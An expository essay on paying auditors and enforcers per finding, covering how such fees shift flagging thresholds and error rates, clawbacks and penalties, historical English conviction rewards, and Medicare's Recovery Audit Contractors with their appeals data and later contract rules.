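# Paying AI auditors and overseers a share of what they find or block

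## How pay per finding shifts a reviewer's errors

Auditors, inspectors, claims reviewers and software testers all examine cases and decide which ones break a rule. Most earn a salary or a fixed fee, but some earn more when they report a violation or block something than when they let a case pass. This arrangement, called pay per finding here, is old. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes how English authorities for centuries paid bounties for the capture and conviction of offenders and split fines with the enforcer, until the practice faded in the nineteenth century. Today, recovery auditors for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, keep a share of the wrong payments they find, and software makers pay bounties for reports of security flaws. In 2026 Medicare began to pay AI companies a share of the spending they block, and there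 are proposals to use similar pay in the oversight of AI itself.

In the 1970s, a justice of the peace in the US state of Georgia collected $5 for each search warrant he issued and nothing for an application he refused. He had no salary, and by his own account he had issued about 10,000 warrants for arrests or searches since the start of 1973. A defence lawyer asked him whether the $5 entered his mind when he considered an application. He said it did: "It's only human nature to me." In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the fee violated the Constitution, rejecting the state court's view that $5 was too little to matter. The justice's financial interest in granting warrants was enough for the ruling. The Court did not need to find that the warrant in this case was a bad one, and the police had in fact found marijuana in the house.

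How far such a fee changes decisions depends on what a reviewer stands to lose by a wrong yes.

### Wrong flags and missed violations

A flag here is any decision that a case is a violation, whether people call it a finding, a denial, a bug report or a block. A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A wrong flag, or false positive, is a flag on an acceptable case. A missed violation, or false negative, is a violation that the reviewer passed or never looked at. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are real violations.

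Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are real violations, a base rate of 5%. Two reviewers each read all 1,000 cases and earn $100 per flag.

| | Careful reviewer | Eager reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 45 | 48 |
| Violations missed | 5 | 2 |
| Acceptable cases wrongly flagged | 19 | 95 |
| Total flags | 64 | 143 |
| Precision | 70% | 34% |
| Income at $100 per flag | $6,400 | $14,300 |

The eager reviewer wrongly flags only 10% of the 950 acceptable cases, but its precision is low because acceptable cases outnumber violations nineteen to one. If half of the 1,000 cases were violations, a reviewer with the same habits would flag 480 of them along with 50 acceptable cases, and its precision would be 91%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of violations.

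The two reviewers may be equally skilled and differ only in their flagging threshold, which is how probable a violation must seem before they flag it. With a lower threshold, the eager reviewer makes 79 more flags, three of them correct, and earns $7,900 more.

A low threshold can be right for the client. If a missed violation does harm M and a wrong flag does harm W, the client should want a flag whenever p·M exceeds (1 − p)·W, where p is the probability that the case is a real violation. The ideal threshold is therefore W/(W + M), which is 0.5 when the two errors are equally harmful. The eager reviewer's extra flags catch three more violations but add 76 wrong flags, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 25 times the harm of a wrong flag. Under a flat fee per finding, the reviewer's own calculation includes neither W nor M.

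### When a flag pays

Let f be the fee for a flag that stands, and k the cost of making a flag, in reviewer time, paperwork and computing. Let s be the chance that someone appeals a wrong flag and wins. A reviewer who loses an appeal forfeits the fee and may also owe a penalty P. Assume that correct flags always stand.

With probability p the violation is real and the reviewer keeps f. With probability 1 − p it is not. The reviewer then keeps f anyway if the flag survives, which has probability 1 − s, and pays P if it does not. The expected gain is

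p·f + (1 − p)·[(1 − s)·f − s·P] − k

and after collecting terms, the reviewer comes out ahead by flagging when

f − (1 − p)·s·(f + P) > k.

Solving for p gives the threshold, 1 − (f − k)/(s·(f + P)). If the result is below zero, every case is worth flagging.

Many contracts rely on a clawback, under which the reviewer returns the fee if a flag is overturned on appeal but owes nothing more, so P in the formula is zero. If the fee is 100, flagging costs 10 and a wrong flag has a 40% chance of being overturned (s = 0.4), a reviewer who is certain that a case is acceptable can still expect a fee of 60 from flagging it. That leaves an expected profit of 50, so the reviewer does best by flagging every case. A clawback alone would begin to deter wrong flags only if more than 90% of them were overturned. With s at 0.4, P has to exceed 125 before there is any case the reviewer would rather pass, and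 it has to reach 350 to raise the threshold to 0.5.

| Chance that a wrong flag falls (s) | P for a threshold of 0.5 | P for a threshold of 0.7 | P for a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 2,900 | 8,900 |
| 0.4 | 350 | 650 | 2,150 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 275 | 1,025 |

For the two reviewers above, a clawback at s = 0.4 leaves the careful one with about $5,000 after costs and the eager one with $9,070. With an added penalty of $350, the careful reviewer still earns $2,340, while the eager one loses $4,230. A deposit that a reporter forfeits when a report proves false has much the same effect as P, but the reporter pays it in advance.

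The weak point is usually s, the chance that the other side appeals multiplied by the chance that the appeal succeeds. Suppose the targets of the eager reviewer's 95 wrong flags appeal half the time and win four appeals in five. Then 38 wrong flags are overturned. An agency could report an overturn rate of 80%, as a share of appealed flags, or 27%, as a share of all 143 flags, when 66% of the flags are actually wrong. Reviewers can also lower s by flagging people who seldom appeal, or sums too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Appeals also don't reveal missed violations, because nobody appeals a pass.

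A large P also discourages correct flags. A reviewer facing a penalty of 2,150 will pass a case that is 85% likely to be a violation, and in practice appeal bodies sometimes reverse correct flags. The formula also assumes that reviewers respond to money as the arithmetic implies, which has some experimental support. In a laboratory experiment, Adamson and Rentschler (2025), *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*, had some participants act as police officers and others as civilians who could produce or steal, and varied how severely an officer suffered for punishing an innocent person. Stronger reprimands, which correspond to a larger P, reduced false punishments and raised civilians' incomes, and crime did not change. Adamson and Rentschler also point out that the usual police statistics, crime rates and clearance rates, don't measure how many innocent people the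 system convicts or how many guilty people it lets go.

### The case for paying by result

The argument for pay per finding is that it could reduce missed violations. A reviewer can miss a violation by misjudging it or by never opening the file, and a salary is the same either way. If the careful reviewer above read only half of the 1,000 cases, they would miss about 25 violations in the unread half and two or three in the other half. The total would be 27 or 28, compared with two for the eager reviewer.

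*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) carried this reasoning far, proposing that private people and firms investigate and prosecute offences and that whoever wins a case keep the entire fine. The proposal was meant to deter bribery as well as idleness. A salaried inspector gains little from reporting an offender who faces a $1,000 fine, so the two can agree on a smaller bribe, but an inspector who would collect the $1,000 has no reason to accept less. An enforcer who lost a case would have to pay the defendant's legal expenses. Those expenses are P in the terms used above, and at s = 0.4 they would have to be 3.5 times the fine to hold the threshold at 0.5.

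A laboratory experiment supports the claim about effort. Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, ran a game in Paris with a potential thief, a potential victim and an enforcer. The enforcer could spend 50 out of 500 points on a 50% chance of catching a theft, and a thief who was caught paid a fine of 250 points. Enforcers were about 30 percentage points more likely to spend the points when the fine went to them rather than to a charity. The increase came from enforcers with low and middling scores on a questionnaire about how serious offences such as drunk driving and fare dodging are. The reward made no clear difference among the highest scorers, which suggests that such pay may also change who wants the job.

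The design allowed no wrong flags, because only someone who had taken points could be fined. In *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, Xiao (2013) studied a setting where enforcers could also profit from punishing the innocent. Once people knew this, they stopped treating punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and punishment lost much of its influence on behaviour. The precision figures would lead us to expect this. The careful reviewer's flags are right seven times in ten and the eager reviewer's about one time in three, so people learn less from the eager reviewer's flags.

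Replying to Becker and Stigler, Landes and Posner objected more to the amount of enforcement than to its errors. Authorities commonly catch few offenders and fine them heavily, because heavy fines cost less than a large police force. If one in a hundred $10 thefts ends in a conviction, a $1,000 fine makes the expected penalty $10. An enforcer who keeps the fine then has reason to spend up to $1,000 to catch a $10 thief. In their model, private enforcement therefore always exceeds the ideal level, though they concede that real public enforcement may be no closer to it.

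They are surprisingly relaxed about wrongful convictions. They list four ways an enforcer can earn more: inventing an offence, accusing the wrong person of a real one, luring someone into an offence, and waiting for an attempted crime to be completed because it then pays more. But they argue that a true charge is generally cheaper to prove than a false one, and that a failed prosecution costs the enforcer money. Entrapment is a recognised defence, and an enforcer who waits may lose the case to a rival. Salaried police also commit the same abuses.

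The history of English conviction rewards partly supports them. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*, examined records of 2,251 rewards the state paid in the eighteenth century to people who helped convict robbers, burglars and other serious offenders. Some "thief-takers", men who made a business of catching criminals, staged crimes and had innocent men convicted. One of them, John Waller, repeatedly prosecuted innocent men for highway robbery between 1730 and 1732. Juries acquitted defendants in several of his cases, and judges distrusted his evidence so much that only one of the men convicted was hanged. Apart from a few such scandals, Clayton and Shoemaker find little evidence of widespread corruption, although they note that it would be hard to detect in trial records.

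That defence depends heavily on the court. In eighteenth-century London, a reward was due only after a jury had heard the case and convicted. Where a flag stands unless the other side appeals, most weak flags never reach a judge, so Landes and Posner's reassurance applies only to the extent that appeals are common and expensive to lose.

### What the fee rewards besides flagging

In practice, violations pay different amounts and their number changes, unlike in the discussion so far. The English rewards show what happens when fees differ. In 1692 Parliament offered £40 for the conviction of a highway robber. From 1720 to 1752, with gaps, the Crown added £100 for robberies on the streets in and around London. An artisan's family lived on about £40 a year, though several people usually divided a reward. While the extra £100 was on offer, over two-thirds more defendants were tried for highway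 robbery at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, than in periods without it. Clayton and Shoemaker caution that the Crown offered the money when robbery seemed to be rising, so part of the increase may reflect more robberies. Still, people did weigh the sums. According to testimony from 1735, a bailiff who caught thieves on the side declined to go after a housebreaker because there was "but forty Pound for taking him".

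A reviewer with limited hours will look for the violations that earn the highest fee for the least work. The reviewer may then miss fewer violations overall but more of some kinds, and those kinds may be harmful. Unless fees rise with the harm a violation causes, the reviewer will spend less time looking for harmful violations that pay badly.

Fees that rise with severity also tempt a reviewer to make each violation look worse than it is. The English rewards were paid only on conviction for the full offence. If a jury reduced a robbery to a simple theft, the defendant escaped a death sentence and the witnesses got no reward. Clayton and Shoemaker think it possible that some prosecutors exaggerated the violence in ordinary thefts to turn them into highway robberies. In one trial of the 1780s, the judge complained that a witness with a reward at stake had "strained the evidence" by swearing,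 falsely, that the prisoner tried to escape. Between 1720 and 1751, juries found 52.8% of those accused of highway robbery guilty of the full offence, against an average of 32.6% for all offences at the Old Bailey. The gravity of the crime surely explains some of the gap. But when reduced verdicts are counted too, conviction rates for the rewarded offences were not unusually high. The rewards seem to have affected the seriousness of the verdict more than whether there was a conviction at all, and a count of right and wrong flags would not show that effect.

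A reviewer paid per finding earns nothing for violations that never happen. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) works out the consequences for a single monitor whose client sees only the number of offenders detected. Suppose people's gains from an offence are spread evenly between zero and the size of the fine, and the monitor catches a share m of offenders. Everyone whose gain is less than m times the fine is deterred, so a share 1 − m of the population offends, and the monitor detects m·(1 − m) of the population.

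If a monitor catches 20% of offenders, 80% of people still offend, and detections equal 16% of the population. If the monitor catches 80%, only 20% offend, and detections are again 16%. The client cannot tell the two apart and pays the same for both, so the monitor chooses lax monitoring, which is less work. Detections peak when the monitor catches half of offenders, and half the population still offends at that point. No bounty per detection, however large, can induce the monitor to go further. A heavier fine on offenders may not help. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that it can even increase offending, because it deters people at lower levels of monitoring and so lowers the level at which detections peak. They also find that a monitor who cares a great deal about stopping offences would monitor strictly without any bounty, and that a higher bounty makes them ease off, since more offenders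 now mean more income.

Competition weakens a reviewer's incentive to hold back. Landes and Posner assume many small enforcers, each of whom ignores how their own work affects the number of offences, because any offender they spare goes to another enforcer. Holding back is therefore a danger mainly where one reviewer has a set of cases to itself.

### Work that nobody counts

Besides flagging problems, a reviewer has to reread borderline files, ask the other side for missing documents, and explain rules so that mistakes do not recur. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. Its running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression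 in favour of the basic skills on the test.

In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks and finds an hour on one about as burdensome as an hour on another, so the worker spends time where it earns most. If the employer pays for one task and cannot measure another, raising the rate for the first draws attention away from the second. The harder the second task is to measure, the weaker the incentive on the first should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when output can be measured well and workers respond strongly to pay. This result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, but a reviewer without one might leave half the files unread.

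Counting a reviewer's flags is easier than judging how carefully they decided to pass a case. Pay per finding therefore gives reviewers a strong incentive to flag cases and none to take care over the ones they pass. Clawing back pay for wrong flags helps only when somebody contests them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, which leaves the incentive in place. An employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. A client could pay one group per finding to search for violations and pay a second group a salary to verify the flags before any fee is due. The salaried group could also reread a random sample of the cases the searchers cleared, because the client otherwise has no regular way to learn what the searchers missed.

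## Medicare's recovery auditors: the fee and the wrong denials

Since 2005 Medicare has paid private firms a percentage of the wrong payments they find. These firms, called Recovery Audit Contractors, check paid claims from hospitals, doctors and medical suppliers. If a provider wins an appeal, the firm returns its fee but owes nothing more.

Congress ordered a trial of recovery auditors, which ran in six states from March 2005 to March 2008. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, expanded the programme nationwide in 2009. By law, CMS can pay the auditors only out of money they recover. The programme now has five contracts, four of them regional and one covering medical equipment, home health care and hospices across the country. In fiscal 2022, Performant held two contracts, and Cotiviti and its government-services arm held the other three.

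### From a paid claim to an appeal

An auditor searches data on claims from the past three years for those most likely to be wrong. Some errors, such as two bills for one service, show up in the data alone, and a computer can deny these claims without anyone reading a medical record. Most of the money corrected, though, is in claims for which the auditor has to request the patient's records. A nurse or therapist then decides whether Medicare covers the care, or a certified coder decides whether the provider billed it under the right code. In fiscal 2022, automated reviews produced 18% of the corrected claims but only about 1% of the money, according to CMS's *Appendices* to its annual report.

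After a denial, the provider has 30 days to persuade the auditor to reverse it. If that fails, the auditor sends the claim to the regional contractor that originally paid it, and this contractor demands the money back. The provider can appeal first to the same contractor, then to an independent one, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council, and finally a federal court. Medicare holds off collecting during the first two appeals, but a provider waiting for a judge may already have had to pay.

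### The fee and the clawback

For The Record, a magazine for medical-records staff, reported that in the early years the auditors kept between 9% and 12.5% of what they found, and people called them bounty hunters. Each firm negotiates its own rate. CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2016* gives base fees of 10.4% to 14.4%, and 15.4% to 18.9% for medical equipment. *Declaration of George G. Mills* (2018) gives a wider range of 13% to 36.34% for reviews of medical records. Mills, the CMS official who oversaw the auditors, made the statement for a lawsuit over Medicare appeals. In fiscal 2022 CMS paid $72.9 million in fees on $506.7 million of corrected payments, or about 14%.

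During the trial, an auditor had to return its fee only if the provider won at the first level of appeal. Since the programme went national, auditors have had to return the fee if the provider wins at any level. This change may not have greatly increased the amount auditors return. In 2022, about three-quarters of the appeal decisions at least partly in the provider's favour came at the first level, where auditors would also have had to return the fee under the old rule.

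CMS later changed the timing of the fee too. Auditors used to receive it as soon as Medicare had recovered the payment. CMS now withholds it until the second appeal is over, according to RevCycleIntelligence, a trade publication on hospital billing. CMS also releases the fee if the provider misses the deadline to appeal.

The auditors respond to the bounty-hunter label by pointing out that their contract pays them only for findings that are not overturned. Those findings include denials that nobody contests. In 2010 and 2011, providers appealed only about 6% of denials. If they appealed wrong denials no more often than right ones, an auditor could expect to keep at least 94% of the fees from its wrong denials.

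Auditors also earn a fee for finding underpayments, where Medicare paid a provider too little. CMS calculates this fee separately, so an underpayment does not reduce the fee for overpayments. Underpayments made up only 10% of corrected claims in fiscal 2016 and 8.5% in 2022, although the fee should give auditors equal reason to look for both kinds of error. Under the contract for medical equipment, home health and hospices, Performant collected overpayments on 84,384 claims in 2022 and restored underpayments on seven.

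Providers have good reason to avoid billing too little, so finding more overpayments than underpayments is not by itself evidence of bias. CMS also defines underpayments narrowly. If a hospital implants a device and forgets to bill for it, the omission does not count as an underpayment, and neither the hospital nor the auditor gets anything.

The fee also doesn't reward auditors for reporting fraud. They are supposed to report suspected fraud to CMS, but they made only six referrals in 2010 and 2011, according to an inspector general's report as summarized by DecisionHealth, a publisher for medical billing staff. The current contract gives auditors little reason to look for more fraud, because once investigators take over a provider's claims, the auditor must drop any it has not yet sent for collection and cannot bill for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts roughly this, since referrals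 take time away from work that earns a fee.

### Short hospital stays

A percentage fee makes large claims more attractive to auditors than small ones that take just as long to read. Mills told the court that more than 95% of paid claims with errors are for less than $500, and that a 13% fee on such a claim, less than $65, does not cover the cost of reading the records and defending the finding. Larger claims, mostly from hospitals, have to make up the loss. Mills warned that if CMS moved all reviews of paid hospital claims to other contractors, it could threaten the programme's existence.

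Auditors earned the most from short inpatient stays. Medicare usually pays hospitals more for patients they admit than for those they treat as outpatients, even when both stay overnight in a hospital bed. If auditors decided that a patient had not needed to be admitted, Medicare would take back the inpatient payment, even if everyone agreed that the patient needed the treatment. Between fiscal 2011 and 2013, auditors reviewed about 3.1 million claims on this question and recovered $6.2 billion, an average of about $2,000 per claim reviewed, including the claims they approved.

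Competent reviewers could also disagree on these cases, because the rule on when to admit a patient was unclear. CMS clarified it in 2013 with the two-midnight rule, under which an admission is generally proper if the doctor expects the stay to last past two midnights. It also moved the reviews from the recovery auditors to contractors who earn no share of the recoveries. The auditors' business shrank at once. They had corrected $3.75 billion in payments in fiscal 2013, according to Snell, in *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*. Two years later they corrected $441 million.

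### The appeals backlog

A denial could cost a hospital several thousand dollars, so hospitals appealed in large numbers. In *Medicare Mismanagement*, Ritchie (2014) testified to Congress for the health department's inspector general that the number of appeals reaching administrative law judges doubled between fiscal 2012 and 2013. The office that employs the judges expected a backlog of a million claims by the end of fiscal 2014, although judges generally have 90 days to decide a case.

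The American Hospital Association sued, and in 2018 a federal judge ordered the department to clear the backlog, then 426,594 appeals, by fiscal 2022. RevCycleIntelligence reported that in early 2020 the department was ahead of the court's schedule, mainly because the judges hearing the appeals were deciding more cases.

Delay weakens a clawback. While an appeal waits for a judge, the auditor can keep its fee, and the provider may be out of pocket or give up. Sheehy and colleagues (2015), in *Recovery Audit Contractor audits and appeals at three academic medical centers*, followed 8,110 audits of inpatient stays at three teaching hospitals. The auditors alleged an overpayment in 31% of them, and the hospitals disputed 91% of those findings. In every finding, the auditors objected that the hospital should have provided the care on an outpatient basis, not that the patient didn't need it.

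By the end of the study, 1,935 of the disputed cases were settled. In a third of them, the hospital won during the discussion period, before any formal appeal. In almost half, the hospital withdrew its appeal and billed Medicare again for outpatient care, to escape a process that averaged 555 days. Official appeal statistics leave out the first group and count the second as money properly recovered. The three teaching hospitals studied had staff assigned to fighting audits and are hardly typical, but any hospital could settle disputes in these two ways. National overturn rates therefore probably understate how often auditors and hospitals disagreed.

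### Why the error rates seem to conflict

HHS OIG's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractors and CMS's Actions To Address Improper Payments* (2013) covers the auditors' work from 2010 and 2011. Auditors had denied payment in 1.1 million cases. Providers appealed 6% of the denials and won 44% of the appeals, so they overturned less than 3% of all denials. CMS's figures for fiscal 2011, reported in HME News' *CMS publishes RAC results* (2013), are similar. Providers appealed 60,717 claims, or 6.7% of those with an overpayment finding, and won 26,469 of them.

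The figures for 2019 look far worse. In RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings*, the physician Ronald Hirsch reported that auditors made about 35,000 denials that year. Providers appealed almost 20,000 of them, and 56% of those appeals, or roughly 32% of all denials, succeeded at least in part.

| Fiscal year | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals won, at least in part | Share of all denials overturned |
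|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 906,000 | 7% | 44% | 3% |
| 2013 | about 1.6 million | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| 2019 | about 35,000 | 57% | 56% | 32% |
| 2022 | 208,770 | 28% | 42% | 12% |

The figures for 2019 and 2022 cover first appeals only. The share of appeals won in 2013 covers all levels of appeal, and a claim could be counted more than once.

Between 2011 and 2019, the share of all denials that were overturned rose about elevenfold, while the share of appeals that providers won rose from 44% to 56%. Most of the difference comes from providers contesting a larger share of denials. Many of the early denials were small, averaging $507 in 2010 and 2011, and a hospital will spend more to defend a $5,000 admission than a $500 bill.

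Some of the difference comes from what CMS counts as a denial. The 35,000 for 2019 includes only findings from medical-record reviews and omits automated denials, which providers can also appeal. For 2022, CMS published both the number of findings from record reviews (109,348) and the number of claims on which Medicare collected an overpayment (208,770). Providers won 24,269 first-level appeals at least in part that year, equal to 22% of the findings or 12% of the claims. Both percentages are approximate, because an appeal decided in one year often concerns a denial from an earlier year.

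The year is also uncertain. CMS's tables for fiscal 2021 show the same number of record reviews, finding rate (about 21%) and range of accuracy scores that Hirsch gives for 2019, but different figures for first appeals, of which providers won 38%. One set of review figures is probably listed under the wrong year. The 2022 figures are a safer guide, and they are also the latest annual data listed on CMS's *Resources* page.

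Unfinished and dismissed appeals can also change the rate. A growing backlog lowers any rate calculated from appeals filed, because pending appeals count as filed but not as won. In fiscal 2016 providers won 41.9% of the 135,492 decisions, but appeal bodies dismissed another 214,562 appeals without anyone ruling on whether the denials were right. If those dismissals are included, providers won 16%.

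### What an overturned denial proves

Hirsch thought a 56% loss rate sounded like 44% accuracy, but that would be true only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. At the other extreme, only the overturned denials were wrong. These two assumptions put the share of wrong denials between 3% and 44% for 2010 and 2011, and between 12% and 42% on the 2022 figures for first appeals.

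The true figure is probably within the range, because providers choose what to appeal. They are more likely to contest a denial they expect to overturn, so the unappealed ones should be right more often. But they also let some wrong denials go because the sum is too small, the deadline has passed or they lack staff. The three teaching hospitals contested 91% of findings, while providers nationally contested 6% in 2010 and 2011. The national figure includes small equipment suppliers and automated denials of minor bills. In a hospital survey reported by RevCycleIntelligence, hospitals appealed almost half of the payments their auditors called improper. The association's audit surveys are voluntary, and hospitals with the most trouble from auditors have the most reason to take part, so such figures describe the respondents better than the country as a whole.

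The result also depends on who hears the appeal. Regional contractors decide first appeals, and in 2022, even on hospital claims, one contractor's office found at least partly for the provider in 31% of cases and another in 67%. The auditors and the kinds of claim also differed between regions, so the contractors' own leanings explain only part of the gap. Judges have more freedom than auditors, who must follow all of CMS's manuals and local coverage rules. A judge only has to give these manuals and rules substantial weight and can depart from them with an explanation. A judge can therefore overturn a denial that was correct under the rules the auditor had to apply. Mills gave this as the reason CMS did not tie the auditors' incentives to how often judges overturn their denials.

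CMS offers two further reasons why an overturned denial need not mean the auditor made a mistake. Providers often produce records on appeal that they hadn't sent to the auditor. They can also correct the bill, for instance by adding a missing code, after which Medicare owes the money. These explanations fit the fiscal 2016 results, when providers won 65% of appeals over doctors' and other outpatient bills, which are often easy to correct, and 38% of those over hospital and similar institutional claims. A denial overturned for these reasons could be called right because the bill broke a rule, or wrong because the patient received care that Medicare covers and the provider had to appeal to get paid.

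As a second measure of the auditors' accuracy, an independent contractor checks a random sample of their findings each month. In 2022 it agreed with 96.8% to 98.9% of them, depending on the region, which would mean that only 1% to 3% of denials were wrong. But first appeals alone overturned about 12% of denials. New paperwork and corrected bills could account for much of the gap. So could the contractor's use of CMS's rules and the approved review guidelines, because if a guideline misreads Medicare policy, the auditor and the contractor can make the same mistake.

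Some appeal results are hard to explain by late paperwork alone. Hirsch reports that one auditor lost more than 91% of first appeals over home health and hospice denials. When nearly every contested denial in a category is overturned, the auditor has probably misunderstood the policy or asked for the wrong evidence. The overall overturn rate is a poor estimate of wrong flags, but CMS can use unusually high rates in one category to decide where to look for auditor errors.

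### The later contract rules

CMS has gradually limited what the auditors can look for and how often. Its April 2025 contract document, the *Statement of Work (SOW)*, requires an auditor to get each audit topic approved before it begins. The auditor's proposal must state how it will select claims, which questions reviewers will ask and which Medicare policy supports each question. After approval, the auditor posts the topic on its website and waits 14 days. It can select a claim for its large sum only if other data also suggest an error. Automated denials require certainty that the claim is wrong and, with few exceptions, a written policy. Any use of AI needs CMS's approval, and a certified coder must still make the coding decisions.

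CMS also limits how many medical records an auditor can request from a provider, usually per 45-day period, and unused requests don't carry over. Each request therefore uses up a chance to examine a more promising claim, even if the provider never appeals. This should discourage auditors from requesting records when they have little reason to suspect an error. But the limit rises with the provider's denial rate, so a denial can earn the auditor both a fee and access to more of the same provider's files.

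The contract also rewards accuracy. CMS expects the monthly check to confirm at least 95% of an auditor's findings, and it raises the fee by 0.2 percentage points for each point above that. The increase applies to all of the auditor's findings, so one wrong finding can reduce its total pay. Suppose an auditor with a 15% fee makes 100 correct findings of $1,000 each. It earns $15,000 plus a bonus of one percentage point, or $1,000. If it adds one wrong finding of the same size and the provider doesn't appeal, it earns another $150 in fees, but its accuracy falls to 99% and its bonus drops by about $190, to $810.

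For an auditor in this position, the bonus works like the penalty P in the earlier formula, whether or not anyone appeals. But at a base fee above about 19%, the extra fee is worth more than the lost bonus. An auditor below 95% has no bonus left to lose, although CMS can reduce the number of reviews it may do or end the contract. An auditor loses the bonus only for mistakes that the independent checker would recognise.

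The second bonus is probably much weaker. CMS expects the auditor to win at least 90% of first appeals and adds 0.1 percentage points to the fee for each point above that. In 2022 the auditors' denials held up in full in 52% of first appeals, or 58% if dismissed appeals are included. CMS calculates the rate separately for each audit topic, so an auditor may do better on some topics. But where it wins about half its appeals, it is too far below 90% to earn the bonus, so losing one more costs it only the fee on that claim.

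A third bonus gives auditors an extra 1.5 percentage points on claims that are less than six months old when the review begins or, for automated reviews, when it ends. CMS wants auditors to examine recent claims because it thinks this has more influence on how providers bill. The bonus doesn't depend on accuracy, and it is larger than the accuracy bonus, which is at most one percentage point.

The American Hospital Association has asked for a stronger measure, a financial penalty for auditors whose denials providers overturn too often. This would be a true P, but it would also punish auditors for denials that were overturned only because the provider found a missing document, so CMS would first have to separate those denials from real mistakes. In its 2016 report, CMS thought corrected claims should be a separate category and was still working on the data to count them.

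### Denials after the changes

Denials fell steeply from about 1.6 million in fiscal 2013. Medicare collected overpayments on 340,596 claims in 2016 and on 208,770 in 2022. CMS presented the smaller number of reviews as proof that it had reduced the burden on providers.

It is less clear that the remaining denials are more accurate. Auditors found errors in half of the records they examined in 2010 and 2011 and in about a third in 2022, perhaps because they set a higher bar for flagging claims, bills were cleaner or the mix of claims had changed. Providers won about 44% of their appeals in 2011 and 42% of first appeals in 2022. If the accuracy standards had made a large difference, they would probably have lowered that rate, unless providers also became choosier about which denials to appeal. The standards probably don't explain most of the drop in volume either, because collections had already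 collapsed by fiscal 2015, after the auditors lost the short-stay reviews, and CMS introduced most of the accuracy rules later.

Fewer reviews also mean more missed violations. CMS estimated that Medicare's traditional programme made over $41 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2016. The recovery auditors collected less than 1% of that, and all of CMS's audit programmes together examined fewer than 0.3% of claims by hand. The estimate for fiscal 2025 was $28.8 billion, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. That total includes claims with missing paperwork as well as payments for care that Medicare does not cover.

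The published figures provide little information about the errors auditors miss, even in the claims they read. The independent checker and the auditors' own monthly quality check both draw their samples from claims on which an auditor reported an error. Auditors must keep for a year the records of claims they passed, so that someone can check them, but these claims do not count towards the accuracy score. An auditor can therefore score 99% while missing many of the errors in the claims it reads, and lose only the fees it would have earned by finding them.

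## What the recovery audits changed in hospitals

Recovery auditors earn fees on payments Medicare has already made, but hospitals that expect audits may also change which patients they admit. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) estimated this change and concluded that it saved Medicare much more than the auditors recovered. The study centres on 2011, when CMS first let auditors across the country deny payment because a patient had not needed inpatient care. In 2012 the auditors did more than six times as many audits as in 2010.

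Comparing heavily audited hospitals with lightly audited ones would be misleading, because an auditor on a percentage fee looks where it expects to find errors. Within each region, the auditors concentrated on hospitals that were small, rural or non-profit, or that had many short stays. If admissions at these hospitals were already falling, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the decline to the audits. Nationally, hospitals in heavily and lightly audited regions followed different trends even before 2011. A hospital's response also affects how much it is audited. When it cuts back on doubtful admissions, the auditor has less to find and audits it less, so in later years the hospitals that responded most could appear lightly audited.

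### Neighbouring hospitals with different auditors

Four firms each audited hospitals in one region of the country, with boundaries along state lines, and some audited far more than others. In 2011 they reviewed 3.3% of the average hospital's claims in the West and 1.4% in the South. Shi took the 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a boundary between regions and compared each with the hospitals up to 100 miles away on the other side. One Oklahoma hospital had an audit rate of 1.4%, while its neighbours in Kansas averaged 5.4%. The hospitals on the two sides were broadly similar, so the gap probably came from differences between the firms, one of which was mainly a debt collector while another analysed healthcare data.

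A hospital's own audit rate could still reflect something peculiar to that hospital, so Shi used only the part that could be predicted from the audit rates of other hospitals in the same state, which had the same auditor. Shi then tracked how each hospital changed from 2010 onwards relative to its neighbours. The data were records of 4.5 million audits, which Shi got through a freedom of information request, along with Medicare claims from 2007 to 2015, hospitals' annual cost reports and a yearly survey of their software. Before 2011, neighbouring hospitals followed similar trends. Shi also compared hospitals across state borders within a region, where both sides have the same auditor, and found no effect.

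When auditors reviewed one extra percentage point of a hospital's claims in 2011, almost 50% more than average, its Medicare admissions were 1.1% lower that year and 1.9% lower in 2012 and 2013. Most of the fall was in stays of two days or less, which were down 4.6% in 2012, while longer stays changed little. The table shows the money involved per hospital through 2015.

| Effect of one extra percentage point of audits | With the 2014 settlement | Without it |
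|---|---|---|
| Fees paid to auditors | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Spending deterred | about $1.85 million | about $1.85 million |
| Total saved per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' compliance costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

In August 2014, CMS offered hospitals 68% of the value of their disputed claims if they dropped their appeals. The first column assumes hospitals got back 68% of everything the auditors had reclaimed, and the second assumes they got back nothing. The fees are the same in both columns because the auditors had already collected them.

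If the audits had deterred no spending, each dollar of fees would have brought in $2.60 or $8.20. CMS judged the programme only by the money it recovered, which left out most of the benefit. Shi's estimates imply that the audits deterred between $2.60 and $8 of spending for each dollar they reclaimed. Shi also cites a study of whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare fraud, which found about $7 deterred per dollar of settlement, and one of Danish tax audits, which found 42 cents per dollar of extra tax.

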